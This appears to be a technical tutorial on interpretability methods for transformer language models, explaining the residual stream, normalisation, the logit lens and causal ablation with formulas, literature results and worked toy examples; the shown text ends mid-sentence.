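# The Logit Lens and Causal Ablation: Reading Intermediate Predictions in Transformers

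## The residual stream, LayerNorm and the unembedding

The logit lens and causal ablation are two methods for studying how a language model arrives at a prediction. The logit lens applies the model's last step, which turns an internal vector into scores for possible next words, to a vector from an earlier layer. In causal ablation, a researcher replaces part of the computation, runs the rest again and measures how the output changes. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computations inside a neural network, and are used mainly on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. They often give different estimates of how much a given part of a model contributes. A little algebra explains the difference, starting from the fact that a transformer builds up its output by addition and rescales the sum before each use.

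### One position, from token to final state

Decoder-only transformers, such as the GPT models, process sequences of tokens. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in OpenAI's GPT-2. At every position in the sequence, the model outputs a probability distribution over the next token.

Take a single position. An embedding matrix supplies one vector for each vocabulary entry, and the model looks up the vector for the token at that position (GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the position itself). The length $d$ of this vector is the width of the model: 768 in the smallest GPT-2, and more than ten thousand in some large models. Call the result $h^{(0)}$. It then passes through $L$ layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. In the compact notation of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), slightly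 adapted, layer $l$ computes

$$a^{(l)} = \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l-1)})\big), \qquad \hat h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)},$$

$$m^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h^{(l)})\big), \qquad h^{(l)} = \hat h^{(l)} + m^{(l)}.$$

Norm is a normalisation step, defined below. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. At each position, it takes in the normalised states of that position and earlier ones, and a mask blocks the later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them, and it works on each position separately. Some models, such as the Pythia family, feed the same state $h^{(l-1)}$ to both attention and the MLP. Both outputs are still added to the residual stream, but no MLP processes the output of the last attention layer.

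Neither part overwrites the state. Each adds a vector to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running total the residual stream. Its value at one position after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. Unrolling the equations gives the final hidden state as a plain sum:

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\big).$$

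One can cut this sum finer. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head takes a weighted average of value vectors from the positions it can access, with weights that it computes afresh for every input, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Textbooks usually describe this differently, with the head results stacked end to end and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that the two descriptions are the same calculation, so the layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. An MLP layer splits in a similar way, since each neuron contributes its activation times a fixed output vector. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, accordingly call anything that adds its output to the residual stream a component, from a whole attention layer down to a single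 neuron, and for simplicity they count the embedding as well. Writing $c_i$ for the output of component $i$, and treating the constant bias vectors as further terms,

$$h^{(L)} = \sum_i c_i .$$

The equation is exact, but it only records what the components added during one run. Every $c_i$ after the embedding is a nonlinear function of the terms before it. For example, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the MLP's term as a function of the previous state plus the attention update from the same layer. Subtracting $c_i$ from the final sum is therefore different from running the model without component $i$, which may also change the later terms.

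The individual numbers in a hidden state also have no fixed meaning. Leaving normalisation aside, Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that acts on it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A hidden state affects the model's output only through the matrices that later multiply it, so interpreting one requires choosing a matrix, and the logit lens uses the unembedding matrix.

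### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed LayerNorm as a way to make training faster and more stable. An earlier method, batch normalisation, used averages over many training examples. LayerNorm computes its statistics from the units of one layer on a single example, and it performs the same calculation in training and in use. In a transformer this means one mean and one standard deviation per position:

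$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu(h)}{\sigma(h)} + \beta, \qquad \mu(h) = \frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d h_j, \qquad \sigma(h) = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d \big(h_j-\mu(h)\big)^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ (the gain) and $\beta$ (the bias) are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Implementations add a small constant under the square root to avoid division by zero.

Many newer models, Llama among them, use the simpler RMSNorm. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of the mean on the hypothesis that LayerNorm owes its success to the rescaling alone. In the form common in transformers,

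$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d h_j^2}.$$

When the entries of $h$ average to zero, the standard deviation equals the root mean square, and LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ only by the bias $\beta$. The divisor, $\sigma(h)$ or $\mathrm{RMS}(h)$, is called the normalisation scale.

Most of this is harmless for anyone trying to take a model apart, because most of it is linear. Subtracting the mean amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix $C = I - \frac1d \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which deletes a single direction of the space, the one in which all entries are equal. The gain is a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$. Suppose the next operation is a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$. Then

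$$W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(h)}\,(W\Gamma C)\,h + (W\beta + b).$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives essentially this derivation. The products $W\Gamma C$ and $W\beta + b$ involve only stored parameters, so a researcher can compute them once and use them in place of $W$ and $b$, with no separate steps for centring, gain and bias. This is usually called folding. Centring can also be folded into the matrices that write into the stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) centres every write in this way, so the stream has zero mean throughout and subtracting the mean is redundant. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) works out more generally when RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm without changing a model's predictions.

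The factor $1/\sigma(h)$ cannot be handled this way, because doubling $h$ leaves the normalised vector unchanged, whereas a linear map would double its output. As Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, an ordinary model has to recompute this factor for every input. Batch normalisation does fold away completely, because its statistics are constants once training ends. The factor is a single number per position that multiplies all $d$ coordinates alike, but $\sigma$ depends on the whole sum, so each component affects the scaling of all the others. Within one finished run $\sigma$ is known, and holding it fixed makes the normalisation an affine map (a matrix plus a constant). Anyone who then changes the state has to choose whether to keep the old $\sigma$ or recompute it, and attributions and ablation results both depend on that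 choice.

The position of the normalisation also matters. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares the post-norm layout of the original transformer and BERT with its successor, the pre-norm layout used in the equations above. A post-norm model normalises after each addition, which rescales the running sum itself. A pre-norm model normalises only the copy that enters each attention or MLP part, not the sum itself, and adds one final normalisation just before the prediction.

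The component sum in its simple form thus belongs to pre-norm models, which *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes as the prevalent kind. Some recent open models also normalise what an attention or MLP part puts out, before adding it to the stream. *Peri-LN* (2025) gives the formula for normalising on both sides,

$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Norm}\big(\mathrm{Module}(\mathrm{Norm}(h))\big),$$

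and Google's Gemma 2 has this layout. The literature does not agree on labels here. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* lists the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 under the same heading, while *LayerRoPE* (2026) classes it as post-norm because it normalises only the output of each block. For the algebra the label matters less than what enters the sum. With an output normalisation, the sum over layers still holds, provided that one counts the normalised vector as the layer's contribution. The split into heads becomes less clean, because all the heads of a layer now share a divisor that depends on their total.

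### From the final state to probabilities

After the last layer the model normalises $h^{(L)}$ and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each vocabulary entry:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(L)}).$$

The entry $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the dot product of the normalised state with that token's row. Let $\tilde u_v$ and $\tilde b_v$ be the row and the constant for token $v$ after folding. Substituting the component sum gives

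$$z_v = \frac{1}{\sigma(h^{(L)})}\sum_i \tilde u_v \cdot c_i + \tilde b_v .$$

Each logit is a sum of one term per component, plus a constant, all divided by the same number. Direct logit attribution uses this identity to credit each component with its own term.

The embedding also contributes a term to this sum. Elhage and colleagues discuss it using a transformer with no layers, which can only embed a token and unembed it. At best, such a model can approximate how often one token follows another ("Obama" after "Barack", for instance). In a full model, the direct path from embedding to unembedding tends to hold some of these statistics too. One should therefore not expect the unembedding to be the inverse of the embedding, since it scores the next token rather than recovering the current one.

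The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}} .$$

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A logit of 12 therefore means nothing until one knows the others. Researchers deal with this in several ways. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, subtract the average over the vocabulary, which gives centred logits:

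$$\hat z_v = z_v - \frac1V\sum_{w=1}^{V} z_w ,$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. A logit difference compares two tokens of interest, often the right answer and a plausible wrong one. Since $z_a - z_b = \ln(p_a/p_b)$, a difference of 2 makes token $a$ about 7.4 times as probable as token $b$, whatever the rest of the vocabulary does. (The phrase has a second use: Rushing and Nanda apply it to the change in one token's logit between a normal and an ablated run.) Or one can simply report the probability.

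The same change can affect these measures differently. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 5, 3 and 1. The first token has a centred logit of 2, a lead of 2 over the second and a probability of 86.7%. If a component adds 2 to the first two logits, they become 7, 5 and 1. The logit difference between the first two tokens is still 2, but the first token's centred logit rises to 2.67 and its probability to 87.9%. A logit difference is therefore useful for comparing two specific tokens, but it does not detect a change that raises both by the same amount. Centred logits and logit differences have a practical advantage over probabilities because they are sums over components once the normalisation scale is fixed. Probabilities also hardly move near 0 or 1, even when the logits change a lot.

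### Reading a state and intervening on it

A researcher with access to a model's hidden states can read them or intervene on them. Reading means recording a state during a normal run and applying some function to it, which leaves the run unchanged. Intervening means overwriting a value mid-run and letting the model finish from there. McGrath and colleagues write an intervention as $\mathrm{do}(A = \tilde a)$, a notation from causal inference. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate the difference with a model that refuses some requests. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute refusal, because earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes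 the refusal rate, that is evidence of an effect, but only for the replacement and prompts tested, and it does not show that the researcher has found the only mechanism involved. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that is observable in activations from information that a model causally uses. Ablation is an intervention, while the logit lens is an unusual kind of reading, since it applies the unembedding to states on which the model itself never uses it.

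## How the logit lens reads a prediction from a hidden state

The logit lens takes the formula for the model's logits and puts the hidden state after an earlier layer $l$ in place of the final one:

$$z^{(l)} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l)}), \qquad p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}(z^{(l)}).$$

Norm is the model's final normalisation. It uses the gain and bias learned in training, but its scale is computed from $h^{(l)}$. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the formula by writing the final state as $h^{(l)}$ plus everything the later layers add, then setting those additions to zero. At the last layer there are no later additions, so the lens returns the model's actual output. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, call the results for earlier layers pseudo-logits, because they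 would be the model's logits only if no later layer added anything.

### From hidden states to a readable table

The researcher runs the prompt once, saves the hidden state at every layer and position, and applies the formula to each. A model with 48 layers and a prompt of ten tokens yields 480 distributions, each with tens of thousands of entries, so the results need a summary. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional summary as a heatmap with layers along one axis and token positions along the other. Each cell shows the most probable token, and the cell's color encodes one number, such as that token's probability.

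The top token alone doesn't show whether the model's eventual answer ranks second or forty-thousandth. Researchers therefore also track the rank of a chosen token, often the model's final prediction. A rank needs a comparison, particularly when the token is part of a name. *Silent Dissent* (2026), for example, looks for particular entities in the hidden state at the end of a prompt. It takes the first token of each content word in the entity's name and counts a hit if any of them ranks in the top 100, out of vocabularies of 128,256 to 262,144 tokens. It then subtracts the hit rate for a control entity, because some names might rank that high anyway.

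To compare whole distributions, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a layer's reading from the final output:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(L)}\,\|\,p^{(l)}\big) = \sum_v p^{(L)}_v \ln \frac{p^{(L)}_v}{p^{(l)}_v}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it becomes very large if the layer's reading gives almost no probability to a token that has high probability in the final output. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the value. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which applies the lens to protein models, reports the KL divergence alongside a cruder measure, the overlap between the top $k$ tokens of the two distributions.

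Published versions of the lens also differ in how they treat the normalisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives the formula as $W_U h^{(l)}$, with no normalisation. In a model with RMSNorm, leaving out the scale changes the probabilities but not the order of the tokens, since dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order. Leaving out the gain can change the order too, because the gain multiplies some coordinates by more than others.

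### A worked example

A toy model has width 4 and a vocabulary of three tokens, T, U and V. Its final normalisation is RMSNorm without a gain. The unembedding takes the logits of T, U and V from coordinates 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and does not use coordinate 4. Before the last layer, the hidden state at some position is $(6,0,0,0)$. Its root mean square is $\sqrt{36/4} = 3$, so the normalised state is $(2,0,0,0)$ and the lens gives T a logit of 2.0. The last layer then adds $(2,6,0,0)$ to the residual stream, so the final state is $(8,6,0,0)$, with a root mean square of $\sqrt{100/4} = 5$.

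| | State | Scale | Logits of T, U, V | Probabilities of T, U, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens reading before the last layer | (6, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 2.0, 0, 0 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Final output | (8, 6, 0, 0) | 5 | 1.6, 1.2, 0 | 0.53, 0.36, 0.11 |

T ranks first in both rows, so a heatmap of top tokens would show no change, but the probabilities change considerably. The KL divergence of the earlier reading from the final output is 0.23 nats, or 0.17 nats with the two distributions swapped. The logit of T falls from 2.0 to 1.6 even though its coordinate grew from 6 to 8, because the scale grew faster.

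### The first results, on GPT-2

The name "logit lens" and the best-known early results come from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, an academic paper, had used much the same technique a few months earlier. It passed every hidden layer of BERT through BERT's own output layer, with no further training, and recovered a good part of the input text. But BERT learns to restore text in which some tokens are masked, so its output should resemble its input. GPT-2 has to turn each token into a prediction of the next one, and the lens made it possible to look for where that happens.

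Most of the examples in *interpreting GPT* use the GPT-2 model with 1,558 million parameters, 48 layers and a width of 1,600, run on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right grammatical type. A reasonable guess appeared somewhere in the middle, and later layers refined it, though at some positions one of these phases was missing. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later gave way to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million" and the final guess was a comma, but the real text continues with "billion". The readings therefore converge on the model's own output, whether or not it is right. In most cases the eventual top token already ranked high by the middle layers, even where it was not yet first.

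GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the lens, applied to the embedding itself, puts nearly all the probability on the input token. After one layer, this concentration on the input token was gone. Measured by KL divergence, the lens's distribution was already closer to the final output, 47 layers later, than to the input, and from there it moved smoothly towards the output. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected a gradual shift from early layers close to the input to late layers close to the output. One commenter found the jump unsurprising, because the embedding depends on only one token and the first layer is the first to add context.

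If the input token disappears so early, it is hard to see how the model could copy one. To test this, nostalgebraist used a prompt in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs in one sentence and begins again in the next. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low at that position until the very last layers. The network must have preserved the word in enough detail to copy it, in a form that the lens did not detect at the position of the prediction.

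An addendum to the post qualifies the claim about the input. A commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance, because it is asymmetric and violates the triangle inequality, so plots of the divergence from the final output cannot show a path from one place to another. He and another reader, algon33, suggested measuring from the input instead. The new plots still showed a fast jump after the embedding, but a far smaller one. The jump was much larger in the first plots because the reading at the embedding gives almost no probability to anything except the input token. With that reading in the denominator of the KL formula, the logarithm becomes huge, and the values went far above 30, where the colour scale stopped. With the input distribution as the first argument, the divergence is roughly minus the logarithm of the probability that the layer still gives to the input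 token. If that probability is one in ten thousand, the divergence is only about 9.

The rank of the input token showed a similar pattern. It often stayed in the hundreds or thousands, out of 50,257, whereas a token that had vanished completely could have any rank. The first "plasma" in the copying prompt was very well preserved, and nostalgebraist guessed from this that early layers keep rare tokens available for later copying. The same post reports evidence against this guess, since "G" and "PT", the two pieces of the first "GPT" in the other passage, were not well preserved. Three commas in one passage also had very different trajectories, so the identity of the token cannot fully explain how well it is preserved.

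### Why intermediate states are readable at all

Training scores a language model on its final output, so the intermediate states don't have to make sense when the unembedding is applied to them. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical network that rotates its vectors at every layer before doing anything else and compensates for the rotation later. This network would perform the same computation as GPT-2 and lose no information, but the lens would return gibberish.

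To illustrate this in the toy model, we can rotate the state before the last layer by 90 degrees in the plane of coordinates 1 and 4, so that $(6,0,0,0)$ becomes $(0,0,0,6)$, and have the last layer write $(8,6,0,-6)$ instead of $(2,6,0,0)$. The final state is still $(8,6,0,0)$, so the output does not change. But the lens now reads three logits of zero from the earlier state and gives each token a probability of one third.

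Nostalgebraist argues that two features of transformers make this kind of arrangement unlikely. The first is the residual connection, which adds each layer's output to the existing state. A layer that adds nothing leaves the state in the same basis (the same assignment of meanings to directions), so a layer has to add something to change the basis. In the rotated toy model, the last layer has to add an extra $(6,0,0,-6)$ just to undo the rotation, and that vector is longer than the state it corrects. The second feature is weight decay, a training technique that continually shrinks the weights and works much like a penalty on the sum of their squares. Such a penalty is smaller for many small changes than for one large change of the same total size. For example, a single change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 add only 0.1 in total. A network trained this way should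 therefore move towards its output gradually, in one shared basis.

The argument is plausible, but it describes only tendencies. nostalgebraist noted that it predicts smooth change everywhere, so it does not account for the sudden jump at the first layer. It also does not explain why models differ. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to several families of open models with similar architectures and found that their states became readable at markedly different depths, even though all of these models have residual connections. They suspect that differences in training put different pressure on the residual stream to stay aligned with the unembedding, but they do not identify what creates that pressure. In some models the alignment is so poor that the plain lens fails almost completely, as Belrose and colleagues found for BLOOM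 and GPT-Neo.

### What a reading licenses

A high score for a token means that the model's own output map, applied to this state, favours that token. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, uses the lens in this sense to test whether an intermediate result is already aligned with the output space. The other common way to read hidden states is to train a classifier on them, but the classifier can learn part of the task itself and so extract information that the state does not contain in a readily usable form. The lens avoids this problem because it has no parameters to train, so its readings depend only on the state and on weights that the model already uses.

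Decoding a token from a hidden state does not show that the model uses it later, so *Beyond the Training Horizon* combines the lens with interventions on the same states. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held with philosophy students, one participant wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle of a model. The participant gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of pairs: man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress, then "pilot" with the second half left open. Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". The readings show that "steward" was decodable from those intermediate layers, but not whether it influenced the answer.

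A low score does not show that information is missing. In the rotated toy model, the state $(0,0,0,6)$ contains everything the last layer needs to produce T, but the lens detects none of it. Intermediate layers also do more than prepare the next token at their own position. For example, they store information that later positions will retrieve, and not all of this work needs to be readable as vocabulary items. People often describe a lens reading as what the model would predict if it had to stop at that layer. That is a fair description of the formula, but the model has never had to stop there, and the top token at layer 10 may no longer rank highly by layer 20.

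The model's vocabulary also limits what the lens can show. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, used the lens to study how models convert words from one script to another. When Llama-2-13B transliterated the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, pieces of the word in Latin letters ("ka", "adu", "va") appeared in the middle and upper layers before the Devanagari characters did. They chose this older model for the illustration because its tokenizer has single tokens for Devanagari characters, while Llama 3 splits them into bytes, which turns the lens output into unreadable fragments. On Llama-3.1-8B they therefore counted how often a Latin-letter piece of the word was the top token with a probability above 0.1. This happened at appreciable rates in the upper layers for all five target scripts.

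### Applying the lens to recent models

The procedure has hardly changed since 2020, although the software has needed updates for new architectures. Wang (2025), in *LogitLens4LLMs*, adapted it to Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 with the same formula. Experiments are now larger, and researchers usually average readings over hundreds of prompts with known answers, whereas nostalgebraist inspected a few passages by eye.

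Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions. They tested four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 four-option questions sampled from each of four datasets. At the position where the answer is due, they ranked the option letters from 1 to 4 by their logits at every layer. They then looked for the layer at which the average rank of the model's eventual choice improved most. In Qwen3-4B this was layer 25 on all four datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, the average rank improved there from 2.42, close to the 2.5 expected by chance, to 1.01. When the top-ranked letter at each layer was taken as the answer, accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.87 and was 0.86 at the final layer.

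They call this the hard decision layer and conclude that the model's answer is fixed there. The jump in Qwen is large and consistent, and fine-tuning did not move it. Other models fit the description less well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the jump came at layer 18 on three datasets and layer 23 on the fourth. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 0.63 after the jump and 0.80 at the final layer, so later layers still changed many answers.

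The lens also doesn't show whether the model chooses an answer at layer 25 or whether the choice only becomes readable there. The model might identify the content of the right option several layers earlier and convert it into a letter at layer 25. The lens would then rank the letters more or less at random before that layer, as observed. An intervention could distinguish the two possibilities, for example by copying earlier hidden states from one question into another and checking whether the answer carries over.

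Curth and colleagues combined the lens with an intervention. Their prompts are short family stories that require 2 to 10 steps of reasoning and end with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model must complete with one of 14 words for relatives. At each layer, they measured the total probability on the 14 words, which shows whether the state is readable as an answer of the right kind. They also measured whether the correct word ranked first, either in the whole vocabulary or among the 14.

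In every model, the lens assigned a very high probability to words for relatives at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. This happened earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, this probability began to rise some layers earlier for the easier stories than for the harder ones.

In almost all the models, the final layers then moved probability away from these words, and the distribution became more spread out. The reading at an intermediate layer can therefore be more confident than the output, as in the toy example. It can also be more accurate. With Phi-4-Reasoning, the lens gave the right answer for up to half of the ten-step stories at intermediate layers, but for only 10% at the final layer, where the top token was often a row of underscores, as in a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Curth and colleagues think this may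 be partly because they presented the stories as plain text, without the chat format the model was trained on. The GPT-2 pattern of guesses that converge with depth is therefore only a rough guide to the last few layers.

For the intervention, they changed one relation in a story to change the model's prediction, then copied a single hidden state from the original run into the changed run to measure how far this restored the original prediction. At the altered word, copying stopped restoring the prediction at earlier layers in longer stories, which means that other positions had already taken up the information by then. The lens readings at the end of the prompt did not show this earlier transfer because they record only when an answer becomes readable at that position.

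## How causal ablation measures what a component does

When Curth and colleagues copied a hidden state from one run into another, they transferred everything the model had computed at that position so far. An ablation usually replaces only the output of a single component.

### The procedure

The study by McGrath and colleagues is a typical example. They used a model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (the answer is baseball). For each prompt, the procedure has five steps:

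1. Run the model normally, store the output of every component, and note the top token and its logit.
2. Choose a component and the positions at which to change it. McGrath and colleagues took one attention or MLP layer at a time, at the last position of the prompt.
3. Choose a replacement, which is a vector of the same length as the component's output.
4. Run the model again on the same prompt and overwrite the component's output when the computation reaches it. Earlier layers do the same as before, while later layers work from the altered state.
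5. Compare the two outputs. McGrath and colleagues subtracted the centred logit of the original top token in the normal run from its value in the ablated run.

In do-notation, with $c_i$ for the component's output, $\tilde c$ for the replacement and $v$ for the token, the result for a prompt $x$ is

$$\Delta = \hat z_v\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(c_i = \tilde c)\big) - \hat z_v(x).$$

A negative value means the component supported the token. One prompt is weak evidence, so researchers average the result over many prompts. Each component needs its own rerun, which takes a lot of compute in larger models. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks in Qwen3-4B. They rank these with faster gradient-based estimates and run real ablations only to test the highest-ranked sets.

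Step 4 is easy to get wrong for attention heads, because most software stacks their results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. A head's segment of the stack has to be overwritten before this multiplication, because afterwards every coordinate contains contributions from all the heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a segment after the multiplication, and compared it with the correct version on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using the task of continuing a repeated sequence of words. The effects measured by the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

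### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The replacement in step 3 determines what the experiment removes. It helps to split a component's output on prompt $x$ into its average over a reference set of prompts and the deviation from that average:

$$c_i(x) = \mu_i + \delta_i(x).$$

Zero ablation sets $\tilde c = 0$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, points out that this removes both the mean $\mu_i$ and the deviation $\delta_i(x)$. Mean ablation sets $\tilde c = \mu_i$ and removes only the deviation. A vector that a component adds on every prompt works like a bias, and later layers were trained with it in place, so zero ablation can do damage even if the component contributes nothing specific to the current prompt. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt $x'$, the donor, so $\tilde c = \mu_i + \delta_i(x')$. This keeps the mean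 but replaces information about the current prompt with information about the donor.

The replacements also differ in how far they push the network from its normal states. A vector of zeros is usually not something the component ever outputs. The mean is closer to the component's usual outputs but may not be one of them. A resampled vector is a real output of the component, which is why McGrath and colleagues consider resampling probably the most principled method. It can still produce an unnatural combination, because the replacement comes from one prompt and the rest of the residual stream from another.

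Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt, which researchers usually want to measure. Spoofing is damage from the replacement itself, which may make later layers process the prompt as a different one or may be inconsistent with other components' outputs. They estimated the effect of spoofing on the indirect object task, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, a constant trained to do as little damage as possible (optimal ablation) caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. None of these replacements contains any information about the prompt, so the extra loss must come from spoofing. Resample ablation caused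 more loss than mean ablation even though it inserts natural vectors, presumably because a natural vector carries specific but wrong information.

Resample ablation needs several donors because the result depends on the donor. Suppose a component writes +2 on half of all prompts and −2 on the other half, and a later neuron passes on positive inputs but turns negative ones into zero. A donor from the first half makes the neuron output 2, and a donor from the second half makes it output 0. The average output over many donors approaches the expected value of 1. Mean ablation instead inserts 0, a value the component never writes, and the neuron outputs 0. In general, mean ablation averages the activations and runs the model once, while resample ablation runs the model once per donor and averages the effects. The two agree only if everything downstream is linear.

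McGrath and colleagues used 15 donor prompts for each ablation. Averaged over the donors, the replacement reduced the ablated layer's own contribution to the top token to about zero, as intended, but the results varied a lot between donors. If a donor happens to favour the same answer as the original prompt, the ablation removes less than it should.

In some experiments, the choice of replacement value makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that are important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zero ablation of these heads lowered performance on GSM8K by 40.6 and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3, with standard deviations of about 6 across samples of the data. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6. But in *Thinking Sparks!*, pilot experiments with mean ablation often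 failed to distinguish one group of heads from another. The paper therefore uses zero ablation for its main results and interprets them only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

Researchers can also choose the donor deliberately, a technique usually called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to zero and mean ablation in most situations. If the prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the donor is "The Louvre is in", the two runs share grammar, language and the kind of answer required, so a patch between them mainly affects components that handle the landmark. Like ablation, patching from the donor run into the normal run tests whether a component is necessary for the answer. Researchers can also patch from the normal run into the donor run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore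 the answer.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

A component can affect a prediction both directly and through later components. The output of a component A stays in the residual stream until the unembedding, so it contributes directly to the logits. It is also part of the input to a later component B, so it can change what B contributes to the logits. Ablating A changes both the direct and indirect effects.

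McGrath and colleagues borrow three definitions from causal inference to separate the routes. Let $Y$ be the measured output, $M$ all the components after component $i$, $m$ their values in the normal run, and $\tilde m$ their values under the ablation. Then

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y\big(\mathrm{do}(c_i = \tilde c)\big) - Y,$$

$$\mathrm{DE} = Y\big(\mathrm{do}(c_i = \tilde c,\ M = m)\big) - Y,$$

$$\mathrm{IE} = Y\big(\mathrm{do}(M = \tilde m)\big) - Y.$$

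An ordinary ablation measures the total effect (TE). To measure the direct effect (DE), the researcher ablates the component but holds everything after it at its normal values. To measure the indirect effect (IE), the researcher keeps the component's output normal and sets the later components to the values they would have had after the ablation.

In the toy model from the previous section, the state before the last layer was $(6,0,0,0)$. Suppose the embedding supplied $(2,0,0,0)$ of this and a component A supplied the other $(4,0,0,0)$. The last layer adds $(2,6,0,0)$. Suppose it gets the 2 by halving A's first coordinate. We replace A's output with zero and, for simplicity, keep the normalisation scale at its original value of 5.

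| | A writes | Last layer writes | Final state | Logit of T | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 6, 0, 0) | (8, 6, 0, 0) | 1.6 | |
| Total effect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 6, 0, 0) | (2, 6, 0, 0) | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Direct effect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 6, 0, 0) | (4, 6, 0, 0) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Indirect effect | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 6, 0, 0) | (6, 6, 0, 0) | 1.2 | −0.4 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the final state is a sum and we held the scale fixed, but they don't add up for every measure. For example, the probability of T falls by 27.7 percentage points in total, while the direct and indirect effects on it are 19.4 and 10.0 points, a sum of 29.4.

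A direct effect doesn't require a rerun. The researcher takes the final state from the normal run, subtracts the component's output, adds the replacement if it isn't zero, and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding:

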